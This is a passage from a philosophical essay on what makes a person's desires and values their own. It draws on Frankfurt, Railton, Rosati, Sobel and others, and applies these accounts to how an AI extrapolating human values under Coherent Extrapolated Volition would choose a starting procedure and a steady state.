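Pigden objects that what ideal people desire to desire could still be bad. He imagines humanity as aliens in science fiction might see it, as a greedy species that ruins every planet it reaches. Our extinction could conceivably be good from the point of view of the universe, but Pigden doubts that even ideal human beings would ever want it as a settled policy, because a preference for our own survival is part of our make-up. This counts against Lewis's definition of value, but not against using the same idea to test which values a person owns, since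 we would expect values that are ours to be stubbornly partial towards ourselves.

### Wanting something for one's actual self

Peter Railton's account gives the idealized person far greater powers. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage from his article "Moral Realism" (1986). Railton starts with an actual individual, A, and gives him "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full information about his own constitution, history and circumstances. The resulting person, A+, makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer determines A's non-moral good (what is good for A, as opposed to what is morally right).

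Railton asks what A+, the fully informed version of a person A, would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself. This avoids the conditional fallacy, the mistake of defining a thing by what would be true under some condition when meeting that condition would change the thing. Suppose Fred is lost in a forest and a map would help him. A fully informed Fred has no use for a map, since he knows every path, but if he imagined himself in the lost Fred's position, he would want the lost Fred to want one.

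In Frankfurt's examples, the same person has a desire and wants it to move him. Railton divides these roles between two selves. The idealized self, A+, has the higher-order desire, and the actual self, A, may or may not have the desire that A+ recommends.

This can make a large difference to what an AI should do. The later Fred wants himself to have equal concern, but he might not want today's Fred to have it, because today's Fred lives among people who would shun a man for feeding strangers' children before his own. The later Fred may also have reasons that took him decades to understand. If today's Fred took on the desire without understanding them, he would be acting on a concern that he couldn't explain and that seemed monstrous to him. Under Railton's test, today's Fred might therefore not own a value that the later Fred holds with complete conviction. The formula of CEV, what we would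 wish for if we knew more, doesn't specify whether the AI should act on what the later Fred wants for himself or on what he wants for today's Fred.

Connie Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of an article Rosati published that year. She objects that a person may not share the concerns of her fully informed self, whom Rosati calls her Ideal Advisor, and may not care what those concerns are either.

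In 1996 Rosati proposed a remedy that she calls two-tier internalism. Internalism here is the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Rosati sets two conditions that anything must meet if it is to be good for a person:

- Under certain counterfactual conditions, and thinking of her actual self as someone whose place she is about to take, the person would care about the thing for her actual self.
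- Those counterfactual conditions are ones whose results matter to her. When she thinks about it in ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself under them.

Ordinary optimal conditions are the best that people can normally reach. The person is awake, sober and calm, and isn't overlooking anything obvious. The endorser in the second condition is therefore very close to the actual person, but differs from her when she falls short of these conditions.

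Under Rosati's conditions, the idealized person judges particular things, and the nearly actual person judges whether the idealized one is worth listening to. Applied to ownership, these conditions would allow equal concern to count as Fred's own value even if he rejects it at first sight today, provided that he cares, when calm, about what the educated Fred would want for him, and that the educated Fred does want equal concern for him.

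| Who endorses | What they endorse | Fred's answer | Where the idea appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual person | A particular value | No, he rejects equal concern for all children | Frankfurt; Russell |
| The actual person | The procedure that produces values | Yes, he welcomes the fifty years of education | Rosati's second condition (for a person thinking calmly); CEV's "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" |
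| The idealized person | A particular value | Yes for himself, perhaps not for today's Fred | Lewis; Railton; Rosati's first condition |
| The idealized person | The procedure that produces values | No, he distrusts the way he acquired the value | Procedures that their own products approve |

The table's rows are less distinct than they look, because idealization comes in degrees. Lewis's endorser has only a better imagination, while A+ knows everything about himself and his situation. Yudkowsky's essay also draws on more than one row. "The people we wished we were" begins with the wishes of actual people, but "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows extrapolated people to replace the procedure that actual people started with. The idealized person's approval is worth least when it concerns only the procedure, since thorough brainwashing could also leave its victim grateful for it.

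### Wishes that nobody can correct

Suppose an AI lets today's Fred choose the procedure and then uses that procedure to correct everything else he wants. Nothing corrects his choice of procedure, so if he made it out of ignorance or self-deception, no later step would expose the mistake.

Actual people could endorse a procedure that stops long before it reaches the knowledge that extrapolation is supposed to supply. A man who has built his life around the false belief that his brother cheated him of an inheritance might ask the AI to leave that belief alone. If the AI does so, his loyalties, the terms of his will and his opinion of lawyers will all develop from it. A young zealot might want an extrapolation that settles every moral question by the scripture he knows and never reopens one.

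Most people don't treat their own methods as infallible. A woman may resolve to follow the strongest argument wherever it leads, then find that she can't answer an argument for abandoning an elderly friend. She can keep the friend and decide that the resolution was foolish because of what she would lose by following it. Today's Fred could likewise reject the procedure he approved when he learns that his education would lead him to care equally about all children. He can't do so if the AI treats his approval as final.

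The infallibility worry is a bigger problem for a theory of value than for a test of ownership, because only a theory of value has to explain how people can be mistaken about what is worth wanting, including how they should form their values. People can own foolish attitudes, and the man's refusal to hear the truth about his brother, for example, is recognizably his.

This doesn't help much in designing an AI, because extrapolation was meant to improve on handing Fred the box he asks for. Some wishes about procedure can be corrected in the same way as his choice of box. If a woman wants to become more obedient only because she believes the gods punish disobedience, she would presumably drop the wish if she dropped the belief. Her own desire to avoid punishment justifies the correction. The man with the grievance is a harder case, because not being told is part of what he wants. An AI could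 model an informed version of him anyway, and that version might be kinder and more reasonable. But the AI could not defend the result by saying that he had endorsed the procedure, because he had refused it.

### Approval from someone the person can't understand

Letting the idealized person decide solves this problem, but the actual person may not understand or want what the idealized person endorses. In a thought experiment known as "galaxy Joe", an ordinary man meets a version of himself that has full information, which requires a brain as big as a galaxy. This enlarged Joe wants a world full of elaborate light patterns bouncing among microscopic mirrors. The concepts that would explain why don't fit in a human head, so he can only say that the patterns resemble happiness in some ways, though probably nothing in that world is conscious. Joe is more attracted to a world of happy puppies,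 but the enlarged Joe gravely tells him that choosing it would be a dreadful mistake.

The story stipulates that Joe would agree if he went through the enlargement, but knowing this doesn't tell him whether to care. The enlarged Joe might have discovered something precious that Joe is too limited to see, or he might have become an alien with a human childhood. Either way, his approval would be sincere and fully informed. Yudkowsky's limits on long-distance extrapolation address results that might be unreliable, but this problem would remain even if an AI predicted the enlarged Joe perfectly.

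The point is clearer with animals. Someone deciding whether to have a sick dog put down would want to know whether it was in pain and still enjoyed its walks. It would be odd to consult an omniscient being that had started out as the dog, and odder still to treat that being's opinions as the dog's own. Humans, presumably unlike dogs, can want to know more and can care what they would think if they did. But this difference supports idealized endorsement only for people who do care, as Rosati's second condition requires.

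The idealized person may not be possible. Philosophers including Rosati and David Sobel have argued that no single person could be fully acquainted with every life open to them, because some experiences rule out others. In Sobel's example, a person who has tried many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as somebody who has never kissed anyone. If full acquaintance depends on the order of the experiences, there may be several equally well-informed versions of Joe who want different things, and Joe would need some way of choosing among them.

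One response to such cases is to keep the idealization small. If Joe had merely read the label on a bottle, nobody would think his preference for the other bottle was alien to him. But a small idealization can't be defined as one that produces values Joe already likes, because that would make the idealized Joe unnecessary.

### Why anyone should idealize

The philosopher David Enoch has argued that subjectivists, who think that a person's own attitudes make things good for that person, have no justification for idealizing those attitudes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out Enoch's 2005 argument and replies to it. Enoch compares idealization to changing a watch's battery. This makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch that works well tracks it better. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and the watch would never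 need repair. Similarly, idealizing a person makes sense if they are detecting values that exist independently of them, but it is unclear what idealizing is for if their attitudes create the values.

Enoch adds that the motives for subjectivism concern the actual person. Railton wanted a person's good to suit and engage that person, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as they are, not an advisor with superhuman knowledge. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories, that the ends we use to evaluate a life shouldn't be completely alien to the person living it. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as holding that a theory of welfare doesn't need idealization.

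Sobel thinks subjectivists can justify idealizing without appealing to independent values. A person who misunderstands an option wants it only as they falsely imagine it. If they would stop wanting it once they had accurate information, then in one clear sense they never wanted that option. Informed desires are more truly for their objects, and Sobel thinks they therefore deserve more authority.

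Sobel also denies that approval from an informed self has to be alienating. If I would love butter pecan ice cream once I tried it, butter pecan suits me, even though I don't want it now. Visitors to a town ask local people about restaurants, and Sobel says a visitor would be very strange to refuse because desires formed with the help of the answers might be alien to him.

This is a convincing defence of informing the endorser. Sobel suggests that it fits Lewis's account particularly well, because Lewis requires only accurate powers of imagination, not every true belief. It also explains why nobody objects to the case of Fred's diamond. But the ice cream suits me because I would like it with the sense of taste I already have. The later Fred approves of equal concern with sympathies that today's Fred lacks, and the fifty years that produced them changed him far more than rinsing the palate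 between flavours changes a taster. Sobel accepts a limit of this kind. He says that an idealization loses its strong rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast of what the options would be like.

His defence therefore doesn't cover the wish clause. If hatred distorts Fred's view of Steve, an AI could justify removing it as a way to correct Fred's beliefs. But Fred may see Steve accurately and still hate him. In that case, making Fred gentler wouldn't improve his predictions, so the justification has to come from his wish to be gentler. That makes the actual Fred the endorser again, even if the AI then asks the gentler Fred what he wants.

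Appealing to the actual person instead doesn't remove Enoch's challenge either. Noggle would give more weight to the desires with which a person identifies more strongly, and Donald Hubin would give more weight to actual desires for things wanted for their own sake. Neither consults an idealized self. Enoch still asks why some actual desires should count and others shouldn't, and Sobel takes him to think that a subjectivist would naturally start by counting them all, endorsed or not. Watson makes the same demand of Frankfurt when he asks what gives a second-order desire its authority.

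Rosati's combination probably handles these cases best. Joe can ignore his enlarged self if, thinking calmly, he doesn't care what that self wants. The man with the grievance can't protect his belief just by refusing to look at the letters from his brother on his desk. But her test depends on what people care about in ordinary optimal conditions, and someone has to decide that calm is better than anger for this purpose. Fred might say when calm that his calm judgments are the ones that count, but say in a rage that calm is cowardice.

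## The regress of higher-order desires

Fred wishes that his hatred of Steve would not move him, and on Frankfurt's account he disowns the hatred by having this wish. But Fred may have picked the wish up from a sermon. If we doubt that it is really his, the account seems to require a third-order desire to be governed by the wish, and the same doubt arises about that desire because he may have picked it up from a sermon too.

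Philosophers call this a regress, a series in which every answer raises the same question again. Nobody supposes that people work their way up the series, and most of us would struggle to form a fourth-order desire if we tried. The difficulty is about what would have to be true of Fred for any of his desires to be his own. The argument runs like this:

1. What makes a desire a person's own is an endorsement, meaning a higher-order desire in its favour.
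2. An endorsement can do this only if it is the person's own too.
3. Endorsements never run in a circle, because each is of a higher order than the one it supports.
4. Nobody has an endless series of endorsements.
5. So nobody owns any desire.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one of the first four statements must be false. Stopping the series at the second order amounts to rejecting premise 2, and we would then need to explain how Fred's wish can speak for him without being endorsed itself. If the wish doesn't need endorsement, perhaps the hatred doesn't either.

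### Decisive commitment

Frankfurt recognized in 1971 the problem that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit. In his view, only common sense and, perhaps, "a saving fatigue" keep someone from refusing to identify with any desire until he has formed another at the next level up. He thinks that a person who kept forming desires at higher levels would be on the way to destroying himself as a person.

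Frankfurt also thinks the series can end without an arbitrary cut. Suppose a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, Frankfurt says, he can properly insist that the question doesn't arise. He has never considered it, but that doesn't make him indifferent to the answer, because in committing himself decisively he has decided that there is nothing further to ask. Frankfurt says the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders.

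Frankfurt offers two explanations of how a decisive commitment "resounds" through the higher orders of desire. Either the commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires, or it makes questions about higher orders pointless. He says it is relatively unimportant which explanation we prefer, but the choice matters a good deal for the regress argument because each explanation rejects a different premise.

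If the man implicitly has endlessly many confirming desires, premise 4 is false. He might have them in the same way that someone who believes a box holds twelve eggs arguably also believes that it holds fewer than thirteen, fewer than fourteen and so on, without having thought about any of these numbers. But those extra beliefs follow from the first one and give it no support. The man's third-order desire would likewise exist only because of his second-order commitment, so it could hardly be what makes the commitment his.

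If his commitment instead makes the higher questions pointless, premise 2 is false, because a decisive endorsement needs no endorsement of its own. This explanation is more promising, but it depends entirely on what "decisive" means.

### Watson's charge of arbitrariness

Watson's charge of arbitrariness is one half of a dilemma. It applies if "decisive" means only that the person will not let the series continue. If the act of commitment does more than that, then in Watson's view commitment is what matters and the orders of desire are at best secondary.

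Watson adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit themselves to courses of action instead of desires. Fred could resolve to leave Steve alone without taking any view of his own hatred, and no regress would start. Here Watson rejects premise 1, the idea that a higher-order desire is what makes a desire one's own. His alternative appeals to what a person values, which raises the question of whether those values must also be made the person's own.

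The charge of arbitrariness is a little unfair to Frankfurt. A man might stop at the second order because he is tired of the subject or because he has no doubts. Frankfurt's example is the man with no doubts, and his lack of doubt is a fact about his mind, not a refusal to answer. Still, the philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, gives a reason to think that this helps Frankfurt less than it should. Piper argues that a person can't simply decide whether any questions remain about something. If the matter is unresolved or suspect, a discerning observer will see the questions however decisive the person has been. Running out of stamina or interest doesn't give authority to whichever desire the person has reached.

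Suppose the hard-working man's sister suspects that he is devoted to his work only because he is afraid of their father. Whether she is right is a good question, and it would still need an answer even if he said it didn't arise.

Frankfurt can fairly answer part of this objection. Piper asks whether the commitment has rational grounds, but people can own commitments that have none. The man's devotion to work could be foolish or come from fear and still be his, and Frankfurt never required second-order volitions to have a respectable basis. If Frankfurt gives this answer, however, he can't use the lack of open questions to show that the devotion is the man's own. The man owns it even though the questions are open, so something about the commitment itself has to explain the ownership.

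### Deciding where to stop

Frankfurt returned to the regress in 1987 in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (reprinted 1988). According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016), Frankfurt concedes that his earlier talk of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure" and that his wording made such a commitment look like an arbitrary refusal to go on. He denies that it was one and uses an analogy from arithmetic to explain why.

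Frankfurt compares evaluating one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can add it up again to check, then check the check, and no rule of arithmetic limits how many times they can do this. People usually stop because their results agree and they don't expect another attempt to come out differently, so going on would be futile. In the same way, Frankfurt thinks, a person can stop evaluating their desires when they find no conflict among the evaluations they have made, and none between these and the ones they could expect to reach by continuing.

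The person ends the sequence by making a decision, and Frankfurt points out that "decide" comes from a word for cutting off. Deciding in favour of a desire makes it fully the person's own, because they now have it by their own will. To that extent the person "constitutes himself". Frankfurt again rejects premise 2, but now he can explain why. It makes sense to ask whether a desire is really someone's own when it occurs in them unbidden, like Fred's hatred, but it seems odd to ask whose a decision is, because deciding is something the person does.

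In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but also notices a jealous desire to injure him. When he decides in favour of the compliment, the jealousy doesn't disappear. Frankfurt thinks the decision changes the conflict from one between two of the man's desires to one between the man and his jealous desire.

Peeters retells the story with a schoolboy who decides to congratulate a rival on getting a better grade. Perhaps he decides this because he wants other people, and himself, to think of him as gracious. If so, we can ask whether he wants to be moved by that wish, and the regress starts again. Frankfurt could reply that the decision is the boy's whatever prompted it. For many purposes that seems right, and we would hold him to his congratulations. But it is harder to believe that he made generosity his own by deciding to appear generous.

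The decision account also leaves out attitudes that people own without having decided on them. Parents don't usually decide to love their children, and it would be strange if the love became theirs only when some crisis made them decide in its favour. Frankfurt's later idea avoids this difficulty, since the regress stops if a person is satisfied with a higher-order attitude, which doesn't require them to do anything.

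### Whether a wish is like a sum

A shopkeeper adds up a bill and gets 412, then adds it again from the bottom and gets the same total. She is right to be confident, because two mistakes would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer. The agreement is evidence about the total of the prices on the bill, which would have been the same if she had never added them up.

Fred can check his wish to be free of hatred too. He thinks it over on Monday and approves of it, then approves of it again on Thursday, but it is less clear what the agreement is evidence of. If the same sermon led to both approvals, he is like a shopkeeper who checks her total on a calculator with a sticking key. She can discover the fault by adding the figures on paper, but Fred has no independent check, because nothing outside his attitudes determines what he should want.

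Some wishes rest on ordinary facts. If Fred wants to lose his hatred only because he believes that hatred causes blindness, he can check whether it does, and the comparison with a sum works well. He can also be right or wrong about whether he would still feel the same after another year's thought, and he can have good evidence for his prediction. So the confidence Frankfurt describes can be reasonable, but it is confidence that Fred's view won't change, unlike the shopkeeper's confidence that her total is right.

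Frankfurt discusses such predictions in another passage, about utilitarians, who hold that one should always do whatever produces the most good. It seems difficult for them to commit themselves fully to a project they might have to abandon for the general good. Frankfurt answers that a utilitarian who confidently expects never to have to abandon it can commit himself without reservation. The possibility that he is wrong means only that he is taking a risk. Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that someone who expects this without qualification has not taken the risk seriously enough, so his commitment is unjustified. Frankfurt seems to be right about ownership, since people marry on weaker evidence and their marriages are still their own. But both are discussing the risk that a commitment will have to change, and a person who ran no such risk because his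 mind was closed would not for that reason own his commitments any more than the rest of us do.

One could insist that a person's wishes can be right or wrong, because there are independent facts about what he cares about deep down. People often discover, for example, that they never wanted the career they had spent years preparing for. On this view Fred's reflection is a way of finding out those facts, and reaching the same answer on Monday and Thursday is some evidence that he has them right. But then the facts would make the wish his before he decided anything, whereas Frankfurt wants the decision itself to make the desire fully Fred's. If the decision does that, there was no earlier fact for Fred's reflection to get right, so reflecting differs from adding up a bill, which has a correct total before anyone adds it.

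The analogy answers Watson's complaint that stopping is arbitrary, because a person who sees no conflict and expects none has a reason to stop other than fatigue. It doesn't answer his other question, which is what gives the stopping place its special relation to the person, because a shopkeeper who adds up a bill carefully makes the total reliable without making it more his own.

### The same regress in extrapolation

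To serve Fred's extrapolated values, we have to choose a procedure for extrapolating them, and many procedures would turn him into someone else. Suppose a value is Fred's only if it comes from a procedure he would approve. Fred today is ignorant and sometimes angry, so we might prefer the approval of an idealized Fred. But we need a procedure for idealizing Fred, and he would have to approve that one too.

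A designer can stop the regress by choosing the procedure without reference to Fred's attitudes. Giving him all the relevant information is the most attractive choice, since he then can't be mistaken about the facts. But a fully informed Harriet would still have to choose between her malice and her wish to be rid of it, so the designer has to add rules for such conflicts. The resulting values will depend on these rules, which Harriet had no part in making.

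The designer can instead let today's Fred choose. The regress then ends at an attitude that is at least Fred's own, though nobody can correct it. But Fred may not have made a choice. If he half trusts the elders of his people and half trusts books, asking the elders which to trust would already be siding with them.

The remaining option, asking the idealized Fred which procedure is right, is circular because we need the right procedure to know which Fred to ask. Self-ratification, where the Fred a procedure produces approves of that procedure, is much too easy to achieve to serve as the test. A hypnotist could persuade Fred that only stamps matter and that hypnosis is how people come to see this, and the resulting Fred would approve of the hypnosis.

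We could also keep adding checks. One Fred might think for ten years, then a second might spend a hundred years looking for mistakes in his work and pass the result to a third. Whatever limit we set, we would seem to have reason to add one more review. Frankfurt could rely on common sense and fatigue to stop an actual person from continuing indefinitely. A computer modelling Fred would not get tired, so it would stop when it ran out of time or electricity, which is no better a reason to trust the last Fred in the series.

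### Starting from the present self

Yudkowsky gives a rule for avoiding the circle in his reply to a reader who suggests that a few unusually wise people might have a better vision of the future than humanity as a whole. He asks how the AI is to know who is wiser, if not by looking at people's own judgments of wisdom, and then says that the order of evaluation "cannot be recursive", but can "iterate into a steady state".

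He explains the difference with a made-up word. Asking what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier is useless, because the question means nothing until somebody has defined the word. But you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. You can then ask a self who is wiser by that definition for a second one, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from where you began. Each round uses only a self that an earlier round has already specified. A steady state is a point where another round changes nothing.

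The rule removes the circularity, but somebody has to supply the first round. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" and that the programmers must construct a satisfactory definition of volition before anyone can extrapolate a better one. Present people's judgments give the extrapolation its initial direction, but the programmers decide what counts as knowing more or thinking faster, and the order of the AI's questions.

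CEV is supposed to look ahead for things that threaten what people will later value, but its own output will be one of the main influences on those values. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that he was still pondering how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

### Three educations for Fred

Much can depend on the first round. Suppose an AI has three procedures for working out what Fred would want, each of which models ten years of his life.

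In procedure A, Fred spends the ten years reading, and arguing with people who disagree with him. He comes to think that strangers matter as much as his own people, and that argument is the way to find out such things. When asked which procedure the AI should use, he chooses A.

In procedure B, he spends the years in silence among the elders and comes to think that loyalty to his own people matters most. He also comes to think that clever argument leads men away from what they know, and he chooses B.

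In procedure C, he travels as a trader. He comes home with opinions from a dozen ports, suspects that he has never tested any of them, and chooses A.

The function f(X) gives the procedure that Fred would choose if procedure X had produced him. Here f(A) = A, f(B) = B and f(C) = A. A steady state is any procedure X for which f(X) = X, so A and B are the two steady states. In each round, the AI applies the latest chosen procedure to today's Fred.

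| Starting procedure | Choice after round 1 | Choice after round 2 | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A |
| B | B | B | B |
| C | A | A | A |

If the AI starts with A or C, it concludes that Fred wants to share his people's spare grain with strangers, but if it starts with B, it concludes that he wants to keep the grain at home. Running more rounds doesn't help, because each steady state repeats forever. Asking the two Freds to settle it doesn't help either, because each thinks the other learned to trust the wrong thing.

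Two of the three starting points lead to A, but whatever support this gives A depends on how we drew up the list. If we divided the silent years into five procedures according to what the elders ate, and each led to B, most of the starting points would lead to B.

The hypnotist's procedure is also a steady state. Yudkowsky's rule handles it better than self-ratification alone, because none of the Freds in the table would choose hypnosis, so an AI that starts with A, B or C never reaches it. Starting from the present self excludes many absurd results this way, but it doesn't exclude A or B, since today's Fred could reasonably begin with either.

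The iteration may also never settle. If ten years of argument made Fred long for silence, and ten years of silence made him long for argument, the AI would alternate between the two procedures forever. With a fixed list of procedures, the choices must eventually repeat, but they can cycle instead of settling on one. If Fred invents new procedures at every round, they may never repeat at all. Yudkowsky would not want an AI to force a choice in such a case, since he says that one shouldn't make an answering procedure produce an answer after it turns out to be inadequate.

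### Stable values and owned values

Yudkowsky foresaw that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different steady states, which he calls "self-consistent attractors", though they might also all converge. He suggests that CEV could survey the possible starting points and end points and extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one stands out as best. Fred's example shows why this may not settle the matter, because philosophers who had spent ten years arguing would probably admire A, while those who had spent ten years in silence would probably admire B. If several end points remain, each best by its own standard, Yudkowsky is content with any of them as long as the future is a nice place to live. He compares the programmers' influence on the outcome to that of a bird chirping outside their window.

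This is a reasonable attitude for someone whose aim is a good future, but it is less satisfactory if the AI is supposed to act on Fred's values in particular. A steady state meets almost exactly Frankfurt's condition for ceasing to check a sum, since the current result doesn't conflict with any that would follow, so an AI has a respectable reason to stop there. But A and B both meet the condition, and an AI acting on Fred's behalf would do opposite things with the grain depending on which it followed. Stability therefore can't determine which of them is Fred's.

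The values a person owns needn't be stable in this way either. The woman who is grateful for her faith but disapproves of the school that taught it to her would not choose that school again. Her upbringing fails the standard of self-ratification, yet her faith may be as much her own as any value she holds.

Perhaps both results are Fred's. A young man who could become either a sailor or a schoolteacher might make either life his own. But he would do so partly by living it, and today's Fred has spent no years with either the elders or his critics. Where the two extrapolated Freds agree, for instance that nobody should kill Steve, the AI doesn't need to choose between them. They disagree about the grain, so there it does have to choose, unless it can wait until Fred has made up his own mind. If it can't wait, it needs some fact about Fred as he is now that favours either argument or silence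 as the starting point.

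## Wholeheartedness, ambivalence and divided wishes

Frankfurt's later work describes people who are of one mind about which desires should move them and have no inclination to reconsider. Whether a person is like this now might settle where an extrapolation of their values should start. If today's Fred felt this way about trusting argument, an AI would have a good reason to begin with the years of reading and debate. But many people are divided about what kind of person they want to be, and Frankfurt's account is much less useful for them.

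Ruth, for example, is a painter with a four-year-old daughter. She wishes to be an artist who lets nothing interrupt her work and a mother whose child can always interrupt her. When her daughter calls through the studio door, Ruth wants her desire to keep painting to determine what she does, and she wants the same of her desire to go to her daughter.

### Conflicts in which a person hasn't taken sides

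Frankfurt's unwilling addict has conflicting desires too, but he sides with one of them and keeps acting on the other, whereas Ruth sides with both. Frankfurt calls her condition ambivalence and its absence wholeheartedness. As Feldman and Hazlett put it in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, a person is ambivalent when she identifies with an inconsistent set of desires, and wholehearted when she identifies with a consistent one. The unwilling addict is therefore wholehearted, since only a person's higher-order attitudes have to agree. The philosopher Greenspan recalls that when she smoked, she would have been content to keep the craving if she could have given up smoking just as easily.

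Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, explains that Frankfurt separates conflicts we can settle by taking things in turn, such as wanting to see a film and to play football, from conflicts in which our desires oppose each other. Only the second kind makes someone ambivalent in this sense. Ruth could paint in the mornings and look after her daughter in the afternoons, but that schedule wouldn't settle what she wants to happen when the child calls in the morning. Frankfurt thinks that when someone is divided like this, there is no definite answer to what she really wants. If he is right, an AI couldn't find one by examining Ruth more closely.

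### Satisfaction without a further act

On Frankfurt's 1987 account, Ruth could end her conflict by deciding. But people make decisions and remain unhappy with them. Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction* (2004) says this is why Frankfurt stopped treating identification as a kind of decision. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he relied on satisfaction instead. A person is satisfied with a higher-order desire when nothing in them tends to change it.

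Satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense is a weaker condition than the word suggests. Satisfied people needn't feel pleased, judge that their desires are good, or intend to keep them. They may even think that some change would be acceptable, but they have no interest in making one. In a passage that Peeters quotes, Frankfurt says that a satisfied person doesn't have to think, adopt or accept anything, and that this is why no regress threatens. If satisfaction were a further attitude, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and then with the next. But satisfaction is the absence of any pull towards change, so it needs no endorsement.

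Frankfurt can now agree that Fred's wish to be rid of his hatred has to be Fred's own before it can represent where he stands. He denies only that a third-order desire makes it Fred's own. On his view, the wish is Fred's if Fred has it and nothing in him works against it.

### Exhaustion and depression

But people sometimes stop wanting to change because they are worn out. Bratman objected in 1996 that exhaustion or depression could produce satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense, and Peeters finds a similar objection in the work of the philosopher David Velleman. In one of Greenspan's examples, she had repeatedly resolved to stop smoking and then given in while writing a paper. After enough failures, she might decide before starting the next paper that she needs to smoke while she writes. The conflict would be over, but perhaps only because she had put her reasons for stopping out of her mind.

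Suppose that three winters of poor sleep leave Ruth too tired to wish she were an artist, and that she has no tendency to start wishing it again. She is now satisfied with her wish to be a devoted mother. It would be strange to say that lack of sleep had made her devotion more her own.

Frankfurt accepts some of this. In lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he says that people can consent to their desires with approval or "in weary resignation", and that either kind of consent makes the desires authentic expressions of them. He finds the same idea in Spinoza, whose highest good he reads as acquiescence in being the person one is, perhaps without enthusiasm. For many traits this seems right. A man who spent his youth trying to be less shy and gave up at fifty has accepted his shyness, and we would call it his. But he was still able to want to change.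 Severe depression can take away the inclination to change anything, and then we can infer very little from its absence about how the person regards any particular desire.

Rostbøll thinks satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but can't be enough, because we also need to know how the person became satisfied. Otherwise the satisfied person looks much like the wanton, who doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt wouldn't accept this demand for a history, because he holds that what counts is a person's present effort to define and manage themselves, not how they came to be in their situation. He does say that satisfaction mustn't be "wantonly unselfconscious", but Peeters reasonably asks how the mere absence of an inclination could be reflective.

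Frankfurt's account of caring gives him a better answer. In his example, we may be willing to act on a desire to flick away a crumb, but we don't care about it, because we wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. To care about something, Frankfurt says, is to want to go on wanting it, so that we would try to revive the desire if it began to fade. A deeply depressed Ruth might not mind if her devotion to her daughter faded too. She would then be satisfied with the devotion without caring about it, and Frankfurt could require both satisfaction and caring. This would handle a depression that leaves her caring about nothing, but not the broken nights, which wore away one of her wishes and left her caring very much about the other.

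An AI that models people over long periods would face the same difficulty. A modelled Ruth could reach one of Yudkowsky's steady states by thinking the question through, or by losing interest in painting after forty simulated years of frustration. If the AI's only rule were to stop when she stops changing, it would stop in either case.

### What people can't bring themselves to do

Frankfurt doesn't think that people can choose what to care about. Love, in his sense, is a kind of caring that we can't start or stop at will, and its object can be a person, a tradition, an ideal or almost anything else. Love creates what he calls volitional necessity, a limit on what a person can bring themselves to choose. His extreme example comes from Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that the preference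 involves no logical error, but he thinks that a sane person couldn't make that choice, and that something would already be wrong with anyone who had to weigh the options before rejecting it.

Addicts and people with phobias also can't bring themselves to do certain things, but their inability is of a different kind. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, which reprints his 2001 essay on Frankfurt, sets out the conditions that Frankfurt adds. The person must endorse the motive that stops them, and must also be unable to help endorsing it. Suppose Ruth accepts a two-year residency abroad, sincerely concludes that she should go, and then can't board the plane. If a fear of flying stopped her, she would be glad to lose the fear. If the thought of leaving her daughter stopped her, she may not want to become a woman who could leave, and may be unable to take even the first step towards becoming one.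 Velleman notes in passing that this seems to bring back the regress, because Ruth would have to endorse the second inability too.

These limits could be useful in extrapolation, because a person can have them while being divided about nearly everything else. They are also facts that an AI might discover. Frankfurt thinks that people can't work out what they should care about until they know what they do care about, and that what they do care about is a question of fact. In a footnote he leaves open whether to include what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, and says this would also be a question of fact. That is a small extrapolation, similar in size to the one David Lewis had in mind.

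But a limit can rest on prejudice. A man may find it unthinkable for his son to marry a foreigner, and equally unthinkable that he himself could come to accept it. The limit is his own, but knowing more foreigners might remove it. So an AI that treated every present limit as fixed would preserve many prejudices that extrapolation was supposed to correct.

Frankfurt goes further and says such limits make someone the particular person they are. In his view Agamemnon, forced to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commands, betrays himself whatever he does, and the man he had been no longer exists, so his story can't continue. Velleman points out that the legend does continue, and that it would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed his daughter weren't the same man his wife later murders for it. Velleman seems right, and an extrapolated Ruth who could cheerfully leave her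 daughter would still be Ruth. Whether the present Ruth owns that cheerfulness is a separate question, and her horror at the idea is good evidence that she doesn't.

### The Rat Man

Freud had a patient, now known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately and also hated him. He had thoughts of harm coming to his father but insisted that they were only "trains of thought", not wishes. He turned his hostile feelings on other people, including Freud and himself. When he first told Freud the thought that gave him his nickname, he broke off to say that such thoughts were entirely foreign and repugnant to him. His symptoms included repeatedly doing things and then undoing them.

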